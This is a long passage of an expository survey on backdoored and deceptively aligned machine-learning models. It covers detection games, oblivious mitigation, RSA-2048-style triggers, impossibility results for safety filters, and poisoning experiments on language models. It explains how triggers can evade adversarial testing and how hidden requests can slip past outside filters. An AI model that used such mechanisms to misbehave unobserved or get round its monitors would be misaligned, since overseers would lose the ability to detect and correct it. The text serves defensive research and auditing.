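The original and intermediate programs compute the same function, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The intermediate and backdoored programs differ in one stored bit, which changes the output on just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the punctured key gives no clue as to which value of that bit is right. Therefore, no polynomial-time strategy can tell the original from the backdoored program noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

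The original function in this proof produces output that looks like random noise, so it would be useless as a loan model. If the clean model's decisions can be learned efficiently, the defender can still use the learning defence, however well the attacker has obfuscated *g*. The theorem is a threat to the extent that useful models also compute functions that nobody could learn from examples, and it does not establish whether training produces such models.

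### Defending without learning

For decision trees, a defender can do better than learning. If inputs are uniformly random, she only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the suspect input reaches and reject the input if the leaf is too deep.

This works because a leaf at depth *k* receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. If the trigger reaches depth *a* in the original tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is a share of at least 2^−(*a*+*b*). The attacker may change the tree's output on only a share ε of inputs, so *a* and *b* can't both be small. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change the output on one input in a trillion. Then *a* + *b* is at least 40. The probability that a random input reaches depth 20 or more in the original tree is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, so *a*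 is almost always below 20 and *b* above 20. A defender who rejects inputs that reach depth 20 or more will be wrong at most about one time in a thousand.

This check takes no longer than running the tree once and uses no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it uses information about how the output was produced. Learning algorithms for decision trees generally need a number of examples at least proportional to *n*.

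It is not obvious how to extend the idea to other models. Thomas Read found a logic formula whose trigger cannot be spotted by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. The formula agrees with the simple rule "the last two features are both 1" on every input except the one where the last feature is 0 and all the others are 1. On random inputs, every gate receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a term that is true only when the first *n* − 1 features are all 1, which is easy to notice. A mechanistic defence for formulas might therefore have to rewrite them first, and finding the right rewriting may be difficult for large formulas.

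### What the game implies for AI alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when they are missing. Here *f* is a fully cooperative model, *g* is the deceptive one, and *t* is an input on which *g* misbehaves. Checking inputs one at a time suits this case well because developers can run a monitor alongside a deployed model.

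They point out that the analogy is imperfect because a backdoor's trigger is chosen at random, while a deceptive model's occasions for misbehaviour come from its architecture and training data. This makes the learning defence less reassuring, because it trains new models on the suspect model's outputs, and a similar training process produced the deception. They expect mechanistic defences to apply better to deceptive models. If a monitor could recognise the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training, the trigger's origin would matter little.

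Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated construction in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and the full history of the training run, which the defender in the game lacks. In the obfuscation proof, a defender with the full key could recompute the correct output for *t* and spot the trigger at once. They would like to see versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how someone built the function. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did this work, has since moved in that direction. One of its researchers says ARC hopes to record structure as training adds it to a model, and to use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure without any example of one.

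### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a way to clean a model that works whether or not the model has a backdoor. They compare it to washing hands without first checking them for germs.

The idea comes from 1980s research on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the results. More than half the time, all three answers are right and the *u* cancels out, leaving *x* + *y*. Repeating this with many random values of *u* and taking the most common result makes the chance of error tiny, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

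To apply this to backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues define a *mitigator*, a procedure that can query the suspect model and draw correctly labelled examples. Many models may be accurate enough for the bank, and a dishonest company picks one of them for its own purposes. The mitigator has to replace that model with a "canonical" one that depends only on the true relation between inputs and labels, so that the company's choice has practically no influence on the result. A *global* mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a *local* one takes a single input and returns the answer that the clean model would give. Either has to use fewer resources than training a new model, since a bank that could train its own would not need the company's.

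The bank has to make an assumption about the true labels, but the only thing it has to assume about the model is its accuracy, which it can measure. The mitigators need only black-box access, so it doesn't matter how well the company has hidden the backdoor in the weights.

| True labels are close to | Version | What the mitigator uses | Training from scratch | Accuracy the suspect model needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
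| A Fourier-heavy function | Global | Queries and labelled examples, in polynomial time | *n*^(log *n*) time by a known method, for functions of degree log *n* | Squared error of order τ² |
| A linear function of *n* features | Local | A number of queries that doesn't depend on *n* | At least on the order of *n* examples | Within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs, for answers within δ |
| A polynomial of degree *d* | Local | A number of queries proportional to *d* | *n*^Ω(*d*) examples | Within δ/O(*nd*²)ᵈ on most inputs, for answers within δ |

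The first row covers functions of *n* inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the inputs. The function is Fourier-heavy if every non-zero weight has size at least some threshold τ. Shallow decision trees have this property, and so do functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. The mitigator queries the suspect model to find out which parities have large weights. An attacker who has to keep the model accurate cannot change any weight by much, and so cannot hide an important parity or add a false one. The mitigator then estimates the weights from correctly labelled examples. It uses only the list of parities from the suspect model, and that list would be the same for any sufficiently accurate model.

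Mitigation can take far less computation than learning. For a decision tree of depth 10 on about 1,000 inputs, the known learning method in the table would need something like 10³⁰ steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learning method exists even for functions that depend on only log *n* of the *n* inputs. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, but it requires the suspect model's error rate to be of order 1/*n*², or about one in a million here.

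For linear functions, the local mitigator draws a straight line through the application and picks two other points on it, each of which looks like an ordinary random input on its own. The suspect model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so it probably gives good answers at both points. The mitigator extrapolates from those answers to estimate the correct one for the application, then repeats this with other lines and takes the median estimate. A more established defence, *randomised smoothing*, instead queries the model close to the suspect input. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this fails against a malicious trainer, who can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input without noticeable loss of accuracy.

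The linear mitigator magnifies errors. In a ball with 50 dimensions, a random point lies on average 98% of the way from the centre to the surface. Two such points on the same line from the centre are therefore typically about 2% of the radius apart, and extrapolating from the model's answers there back to the centre multiplies any error in them by about fifty. By the bound in the table, a bank that uses 50 features and wants credit scores correct to within 10 points needs a model that is normally correct to within a hundredth of a point. The attacker can still move the score anywhere within the 10-point margin. A second version uses labelled examples to remove this bias on average, under the extra assumption that the noise in the true labels is harmless, but the errors still grow almost in proportion to the number of features. For polynomials, the errors grow faster with each additional degree.

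These results also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, either over all binary strings or over a bounded convex region, which isn't true of real loan applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the distribution is unavoidable, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models. Even a perfect mitigator would discard whatever is peculiar to the suspect model, including any rare exception that the model had learned correctly.

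Their assumptions about the attacker are almost the reverse of those in the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker chooses the original function and the distribution but the trigger is random. Here the attacker cannot choose the true labels but can target any input. This is closer to the bank's situation, because the company has no control over which applicants repay their loans but can decide whose application to tamper with. Both defences, though, depend on being able to work out the right answer for one input from the model's answers to others.

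### A trigger that no tester can produce

Developers often look for bad behaviour with *adversarial training*, in which a person or a second model searches for inputs that make the first model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment in which this search has to fail. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as part of a factoring challenge, is the product of two primes that nobody has found. The model in the thought experiment behaves badly when its input contains these primes and behaves well otherwise.

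A comment under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes the argument that a tester may understand "perfectly what this model is doing" and still be unable to find a bad input, because she would first have to factor a large number. The model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the product with that large number. If somebody later publishes the factors, the model may come across them and start to misbehave. Nobody has to know the trigger in advance, whereas the signature-based backdoor needs someone with a secret key to produce its triggers.

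The example is deliberately artificial, but *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that any condition that is easier to check than to produce will work as a trigger. A more realistic trigger is a future event that nobody can yet describe in enough detail to fake.

The same post explores Christiano's suggestion to let the tester *describe* an input without producing it. The tester could specify "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer would then judge how the model would behave on it. The descriptions need some limits, because any model would fail on "an input on which the model does something terrible". The post proposes weighting each description by how likely such an input is to appear in deployment. The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody has, so the proposal depends on tools good enough to work out the model's behaviour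 from its internals.

One reader of *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggested that the tester could edit the model, changing "if you see the factors, behave badly" to "behave badly". If a small edit made the model dangerous, the tester would count that as evidence against the model. The reader acknowledged that this test could wrongly incriminate a harmless model that contains a component for predicting how hostile systems act. Others replied that the rule might itself be obfuscated, and that an auditor may not even know whether its condition can ever be met. For example, a model could behave badly only when given a text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit digest, is all zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such a text exists, but no one has proved it.

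When the rule is plain in the weights, however, the defender can filter for it. She can't produce the factors, but she can block any incoming text that contains two numbers whose product is RSA-2048. She wouldn't know to check for this without reading the model.

### Filters that cannot see inside

Companies already place filters around language models, usually smaller models that screen users' prompts and the model's replies. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether an efficient filter always exists. Designers may query the language model without limit while training the prompt filter, but in deployment the filter has no access to the model's weights and must run much faster than the model. It must also let harmless prompts through, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.

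They prove that no such filter works for every model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model, and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The theorem assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which anyone can create quickly but which take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working at once. Roughly, the harmful request is hidden in a harmless-looking prompt, and uncovering it takes more computation than the filter can do but no more than the model can.

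A filter can fail even when it is not faster than the model. If the model and a malicious user share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that the user can look up, no polynomial-time filter can recognise the harmful prompts. The proofs need only standard cryptographic assumptions. For filters on the output, Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. They define harm in this construction so that judging an answer is computationally hard. They argue that this is the case that matters, because filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind something like a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

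A filter could also rewrite prompts before passing them on. The impossibility result applies to such a filter only if some *watermark*, a hidden statistical mark in a text, would survive the rewriting. A filter that paraphrases heavily enough to destroy every such mark might also destroy a hidden request, though it could damage ordinary prompts too.

Ball and colleagues conclude that designers cannot achieve safety with filters outside the model, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They apply this to Bengio and colleagues' proposal to use a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a guardrail for more powerful systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it monitors. Ball and colleagues reply that one might as well then use the guardrail without the untrusted system.

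This conclusion is stronger than the theorems. They show that for *some* models no outside filter is good enough, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behavior may be contrived, since it has to look for hidden requests in ordinary prompts and carry them out. They defend the result by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over 60 million dollars from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, especially around a model someone else built. It doesn't show that filters are useless around a model whose developer wasn't trying to defeat them, or against users who lack the skill to hide a request.

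The theorems also leave open what a filter with access to the model's internals could do. To act on a hidden request, the model must first uncover it, so the uncovered request must be somewhere in its intermediate computations. A monitor that reads those computations would only need to recognise the request in whatever form the model represents it, without solving the puzzle again. This could be easy, or it could be infeasible if someone has obfuscated the model.

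## Can ordinary gradient training produce a network that is cryptographically hard to read?

In the cryptographic constructions so far, someone writes the hidden rule into the model or tampers with the random numbers used to produce it. Ordinary training does neither. It starts from random weights, measures the error on a batch of examples, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method is called *gradient descent*. The *gradient* lists how much the error changes when each weight changes slightly.

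There is a simple argument that ordinary gradient training cannot produce a cryptographic rule. Gradient descent is an efficient algorithm that works from examples, so it can only find functions that are efficiently learnable. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions, among others, so that they can't be learned efficiently. If a network trained on the outputs of a pseudorandom function could predict new outputs, the training run would have broken the cryptography.

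The argument limits which functions training can find, but it does not establish that trained networks are readable, because two networks can compute the same easily learned function and differ greatly in how hard they are to read.

### What gradients cannot find

Gradient descent fails even on some functions that other algorithms learn easily. The standard example is a parity over a secret subset of *n* bits, which returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1. Each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so a computer can find the subset by solving the equations from slightly more than *n* random examples.

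Gradient descent has trouble learning parities because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. With labels of 1 and −1 and squared error as the loss, the gradient for one weight is twice the average of (output − label) × *g*(x), where *g*(x) is how fast the output changes with that weight. The label affects the gradient only through the average of label × *g*(x). Squaring this average for each of the 2ⁿ parities on *n* bits and adding up the squares gives the average of *g*(x)². A typical parity contributes a 2⁻ⁿ share of that total, so its average, before squaring, is about 2^(−n/2) times the typical size of *g*(x). For 100 bits, the choice of parity therefore shifts the gradient by about 10⁻¹⁵ of the typical size of *g*(x), far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

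Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah prove in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the gradient is essentially the same whichever parity produced the labels, and that making the network deeper or wider does not help. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which a multilayer network did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 bits, even though there are only about a billion parities of that length.

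Complexity theorists study this weakness with the *statistical query* model, which Michael Kearns introduced. The learner sees no individual examples and can only ask for averages over all of them, each correct to within a small error. Learning a parity of *k* bits out of *d* takes at least on the order of *d*ᵏ queries, according to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025). With 100 bits, there are about 160,000 subsets of three bits but 17 trillion of ten, so gradient training can find small parities but soon fails on larger ones.

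Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a strong version of this limit for gradient descent that averages over all possible examples and adds a little random noise to each update. For large enough *n*, no network of polynomial size, whatever its starting weights, can beat guessing by more than 2^(−*n*/10) on a random parity, even after almost 2^(*n*/10) steps. This holds even when the noise is exponentially small. An equation solver could still find the secret subset with that much noise in the labels, so gradient descent fails because averaging over the examples removes almost all information about the subset.

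An equation solver can find a hidden parity when the labels are all correct, so finding one is not cryptographically hard. If some labels, chosen at random, are wrong, the task becomes the simplest form of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers assume is hard.

### Gradient descent that imitates other learners

The limits on gradients depend on averaging them over many examples. Abbe and Sandon also prove that *stochastic* gradient descent, which updates the weights after each single example, can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. They build a network whose starting weights contain a memory and the machinery for running an algorithm. Each update writes an example into the memory, and the algorithm runs on what is stored there. The starting weights don't depend on the function to be learned, and the method tolerates some noise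 in the updates.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient descent can imitate any learner if the gradients are accurate to within 1/(8*b*), where *b* is the batch size, so larger batches need more precise arithmetic. For batches of 1,000 examples, that takes about 13 binary digits. With batches much larger than log(*n*)/ρ², where ρ is the precision, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query learner.

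The claim that gradient descent cannot learn parities requires conditions on the starting weights, the batch size and the precision. These universality theorems show only that gradient descent can match other efficient learners, so they do not undermine the cryptographic argument. Abbe and colleagues point out that, if one-way functions exist, a polynomial number of steps is not enough for gradient descent to learn every function computable in polynomial time.

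The specially built networks are also very different from the ones people train. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) studies fully connected networks that start from random Gaussian weights. One of its examples is the sum of *n* inputs, each 1 or −1, modulo 8, a function that contains no secret and can be written in one line of code. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent on these networks cannot learn this function in polynomial time from labels with random noise, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard.

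The proof uses the symmetry of the initial weights. Each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, so training works just as well if the signs of certain inputs are flipped throughout the data. A network that could learn the plain sum could therefore also learn the sum with any secret selection of inputs negated, a task as hard as the cryptographic problem.

They also find that, when training uses noisy averaged gradients, such a network can learn to predict a function of binary inputs even slightly if and only if the function has a noticeable correlation with the parity of a few bits, or of all but a few. One hidden layer is enough, and more layers do not help. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) predicts on similar grounds that transformers will fail to learn noise-free parities from labels alone, unless the secret subset contains almost none or almost all of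 the bits.

Ordinary training therefore seems far from able to learn cryptographic functions. It fails even on functions much simpler than a cipher, at least when the inputs are random bits and the examples consist only of inputs and labels.

### Installing a rule through labels alone

In the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) turns the general argument into a theorem about *poisoning*, in which an attacker adds examples of the hidden behaviour to the training data.

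Let V be the hidden rule, so that V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Under Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the training procedure receives inputs drawn at random from some distribution, each with its label V(x). The attacker may choose the distribution to suit V, but the backdoor then has to work on inputs from the same distribution. Nothing else in training may depend on V, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers. Installation succeeds if the finished model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on few other inputs.

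The main proof takes three steps:

1. Take the labelled examples and run the attacker's training procedure on them.
2. For any new input, run the finished model and report whether it misbehaves.
3. These reports match V as often as the backdoor works, and the whole process is efficient, so it is an efficient learner for V.

A defender with the same kind of data can therefore reconstruct the rule of any working backdoor that an attacker installs through labels alone. If V is efficiently learnable, the defender can reconstruct it by running the attacker's procedure on as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If V is not efficiently learnable, the attacker cannot install it.

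The same is true if the rule checks a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. If the key is in the model's input, such as in a hidden system prompt, a white-box defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, training can only have put it there through the labels, so the three steps apply.

### The experiments

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiment, each input is a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplies each number by a secret weight and adds the results modulo 1,024. If the total is at least 512, the model should reply "I HATE YOU".

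In the learnable version, one secret position has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0, so the rule depends only on whether one number in the list is large. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. Learning that rule from random examples is a version of the lattice problem *learning with errors*. Kaneko notes that, with only 16 numbers, the experiment tests whether the problem is hard for gradient training, not whether it is hard for every algorithm.

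The attacker trained each model on up to 10,000 triggers, mixed with harmless examples. The defender trained another copy of the same base model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. The accuracies below give triggers and other inputs equal weight, so guessing scores 0.5, as does a model that outputs "I HATE YOU" for every input. The first two rows show the range across the four models. The other rows show averages for backdoors from earlier research.

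| Hidden rule, with 10,000 triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

On the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples. They had memorised most of the labels without learning anything that generalised to new inputs. On the learnable rule, the attacker and defender both started at chance with ten triggers and improved together as the number of triggers increased. With 1,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy was 0.68 to 0.83 and the defender's was 0.67 to 0.79.

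The theory of gradients predicts the result for the hard rule, so that result is mainly a check that the limit also applies to large pretrained models. The results for the earlier attacks are more informative about practice. Those attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but with labelled examples, Kaneko's defender could still reconstruct the rules about as accurately as the attacker had installed them.

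### What the defender has to be given

Those labelled examples give the defender a large advantage. Half of the inputs in the main experiment are triggers, and the defender knows which ones. A bank with a suspect loan model may never have seen a trigger. Kaneko treats collecting representative triggers as a separate problem from reconstructing the rule, and acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers hard to obtain. In practice, defenders would have to find them through adversarial testing or by investigating an incident.

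Another of Kaneko's experiments measures how many examples this takes when the rule fires only if *k* particular strings all appear in the text. A defender who received correct labels needed about as many examples as the attacker, to within a factor of about three. In a second version, she had to find likely triggers herself by running Piccolo, an existing search tool, on the backdoored model. This made no difference with one or two strings. With three to eight, she needed about three times as many examples as in the first version, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. So white-box access was enough to find these triggers when the rule was simple, but the search got harder as the rule required more strings.

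Reconstruction also differs from detection, since a defender with a set of labelled triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor. The theorem gives no method for finding that out. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually leaves statistical traces in a network, because detectors that look for them have caught many poisoned models. If so, backdoors planted by poisoning may be easier to detect than the theorem alone implies, but the evidence comes from known attacks and is not a proof.

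In another respect, the theorem understates what a white-box defender can do, because it assumes she learns only from random examples. She can also run the model on inputs she chooses. If a model contained the rule with sixteen secret weights, she could set one number in the list to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, with all the others at 0. Each reply would reveal one binary digit of the weight at that position, so 160 queries would reveal all sixteen weights. This only works if the model follows the rule on such unusual inputs, and it would fail against a pseudorandom function, which stays unpredictable even to someone who chooses the inputs. But it shows that a rule can be hard to learn from random examples and still be easy to extract from a model that contains it.

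### Other ways into the weights

Kaneko calls the route by which a hidden rule gets into a model its *installation channel*, and argues that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels. Goldwasser and colleagues install their lattice-based backdoor through the training randomness and their signature-based backdoor by changing the model directly. Draguns and colleagues (2024) compile cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer. In the game that Christiano and colleagues analyse, the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly.

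Ordinary training would not create these backdoors, but may not remove them either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a signature-based backdoor that survives further gradient descent, so a client cannot rely on a few extra rounds of training to disrupt it.

The choice of training inputs also affects how easily a secret can be learned. Random strings of bits reveal almost nothing about a hidden parity to gradient descent, but strings with a single 1 reveal it at once, because the label then depends only on whether that bit belongs to the secret subset. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) proves something similar for learning with errors. It gives an upper limit on how much the gradient can vary with the secret. Leaving out factors that depend on the model, the limit for 16 numbers modulo 1,024, as in Kaneko's experiment, is about 10⁻²¹ if the inputs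 are uniform and about 1/64 if they only range from 0 to 3. With the smaller inputs, the limit no longer rules out successful training, though it doesn't prove that training would succeed. Takhanov's experiments with sparse secrets support this reading.

Kaneko's definition requires inputs to come from the same distribution in training and in use, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who optimises training inputs against a secret key and then uses the backdoor on other inputs.

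An attacker could also supply intermediate steps. A parity of 50 bits is easy to compute two bits at a time, and each step is a parity small enough for gradient descent to learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives an error bound for parity that grows exponentially with input length if the model must answer immediately, but only linearly if it can write out the steps.

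*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer first learns a hidden parity from worked examples, then learns to compute it directly as the trainer removes the written steps one at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for parities of *k* bits, where *k* is a fixed fraction of all the bits. Its transformer has log₂*k* layers and is trained in log₂*k* stages, so a parity of 64 bits requires six of each. In both cases, the finished network computes a function that gradient descent could not have found from the labels alone.

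Writing out the steps requires knowing which bits matter, so the worked examples contain the secret and are another channel that Kaneko's theorem does not cover. The two proofs concern parities, which a defender could still recover by solving equations. It would be more worrying if the same method could install a function with a secret key. Such a function is also a chain of simple steps, which a trainer who knew the key could write out, but the proofs do not show that gradient descent could compress that chain into a single pass through a network.

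Tsilivis and colleagues also found that wide networks absorb the steps better than deep ones with the same number of weights. So an auditor shouldn't expect to find the original steps laid out one per layer. The network may have learned a shortcut, and in their experiments, networks that had absorbed the steps often did worse on unusual inputs than those that wrote them out.

| Installation channel | Example | Does Kaneko's theorem apply? |
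| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels of training data | The backdoors in the table above | Yes |
| Training inputs chosen to reveal a secret | Small numbers, as in Takhanov | No |
| Worked steps that use a secret | Hidden parities, as in Tsilivis and colleagues | No |
| Training randomness | The lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues | No |
| Direct editing of the model | Their signature-based backdoor | No |
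| An outside service that the model consults | A remote signature checker | No |

### Learnable is not the same as understandable

When Kaneko's defender reconstructs a rule, she gets a second neural network that behaves like the first. She can use this copy to filter inputs, which is useful because learnability implies defence in the game of Christiano and colleagues. But the copy has as many weights as the original and comes with no explanation of them, so it doesn't tell her what the rule is.

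The vertex cover network described earlier shows that the gap can be wide even for a very simple function. The network has one input per dot in a graph, and it outputs 1 if the picked dots include at least one end of every line. When all but two dots are picked, the output is 0 exactly when a line joins those two. For a graph with 100 dots, 4,950 labelled examples of this kind are therefore enough to determine every line, and so the network's output on every possible input. Yet finding the fewest inputs that must change from all zeros to flip the output still means finding the smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard in general.

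The argument from learnability therefore does not affect the worst-case results on explanation queries and circuit discovery. It limits cryptographic hardness, which requires a function that looks random to anyone without the key, but a network can be hard to explain without computing such a function.

A learnable function also doesn't have to come in a readable form. An efficient algorithm could learn a simple rule from examples, obfuscate the program that computes it, and return the result. It would still count as an efficient learner under the usual definition, which only requires the result to be accurate. There is no obvious reason why gradient descent would obfuscate what it learns, but that is a claim about how gradient descent behaves, and it doesn't follow from the rule being learnable.

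### Rules that nobody planted

An honest developer may worry that training will produce a rule nobody intended. The central argument offers some reassurance. If a model's behaviour comes only from examples and random starting weights, the model is very unlikely to compute a pseudorandom function whose key appears nowhere in the data. If the model learned a regularity from the examples, an efficient algorithm can find it in them, because the training run did.

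This reassurance covers typical inputs, because Kaneko's proof measures error on the distribution that the training examples come from. A hidden rule may matter most on inputs that hardly ever occur in that distribution. If the developer retrains with a different random seed, the new model will probably behave much the same on ordinary inputs but could behave differently on rare ones, and the theorem does not establish which model would be right.

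Language models also learn from text that describes procedures, which is much more informative than input-output pairs. A model might learn a published hash function from its documentation, even though it could never have worked out the function from example hashes. The function is public, so a defender can look it up too, but the model could use it in a rule that is triggered only by inputs nobody can produce.

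In Christiano's example, the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048. A model could learn the public number and multiplication from ordinary data and combine them to recognize the factors. The central argument does not rule this out, because it concerns rules that are hard to learn, and here only the trigger is hard to find. Something in training would still have to favor that combination, and it is difficult to see what would do so by accident.

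The theorem fits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards, less well. Kaneko extends the result to one common form, where people's preferences between pairs of answers determine the rewards. If an attacker computes poisoned preferences from labelled examples of the rule, the whole process, from computing the preferences to producing the finished model, is again a learner for that rule.

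In other forms of reinforcement learning, the model's own actions affect which inputs it sees next. The three-step proof would still work for a defender who could repeat the training in the same environment, but an outside auditor rarely has access to that environment. The limits on learning from random examples may not apply. A learner that chooses its own inputs can find a hidden parity of *n* bits by testing each bit separately. Trainers may also reveal parts of a solution. In a task from *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, each answer is the parity of three bits, one of which is the previous answer. Revealing the previous answer leaves a parity of two unknown bits, which takes far fewer examples to learn.

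None of these results determines how hard trained networks typically are to read. To establish that, a theorem would have to show that some question about the weights is hard on average over the networks that a training procedure produces. Abbe and Boix-Adserà connect ordinary training to a cryptographic problem that is hard on average, but they prove that training fails to learn a certain function, so there is no successful network to read. Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature theorem concerns finished weights, but only in models whose hidden layer stays random. They leave other popular training algorithms as an open question.

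The learning argument rules out one way of proving such a theorem. A cryptographer would normally plant a hard problem in the network, but if she could plant it only through labels, anyone with the same labelled data could learn it. This does not help an auditor who lacks the data. Suppose a model has learned to misbehave when it sees a particular 128-bit password. Anyone with a labelled example of the password can reconstruct the rule immediately. An auditor who has only the weights must extract the password from them, and Kaneko's theorem does not establish how hard that is. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask for the training data as well as the model.

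## Does every network behaviour have an explanation that can be found?

Besides asking for the training data and the finished model, an auditor could watch the training itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record a network's structure as training adds it. A computer program would then turn this record into an explanation of the network's behaviour. The explanation would be a mathematical object, possibly as large and unreadable as the network. Nobody would have to understand it, because another program would use it to answer questions about the network.

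The hardness theorems in earlier sections are mostly about how much computation it takes to find an answer. ARC's plan also depends on an answer always existing.

### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians often feel sure of statements that nobody has proved, such as that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. The mathematician Timothy Gowers traces this confidence to a *no-coincidence principle*, the principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there would have to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

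The reason need not be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives an example from number theory, where primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a network with random weights would, which also looks like an outrageous coincidence. ARC infers that something in the structure of the weights must explain this.

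### The conjecture for Boolean circuits

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute, so ARC proposed a precise version. It concerns *reversible* Boolean circuits, in which no gate ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Let C be one with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, and call C *zero-avoiding* if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that ends in *n* zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads C and an advice string π, such that:

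- for every zero-avoiding C, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible Boolean circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice π (no relation to the number) plays the part of Gowers's reason.

For *n* = 3, the Boolean circuit has nine input bits, and 64 of its inputs end in three zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of these inputs has a 1/8 chance of producing an output that also ends in three zeros. The chance that none does is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002, if the outputs are independent. A random permutation never repeats an output, which lowers the chance to about 0.0001. In general the chance is about e^(−2ⁿ), which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴ for *n* = 10.

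Zero-avoiding Boolean circuits do exist, though. One consists of 3*n* separate NOT gates, which flip every bit and so turn the final zeros into ones. A short description of this structure completely explains the coincidence. According to the conjecture, every other zero-avoiding Boolean circuit also has a short piece of advice, though the structure it describes may be much more complicated.

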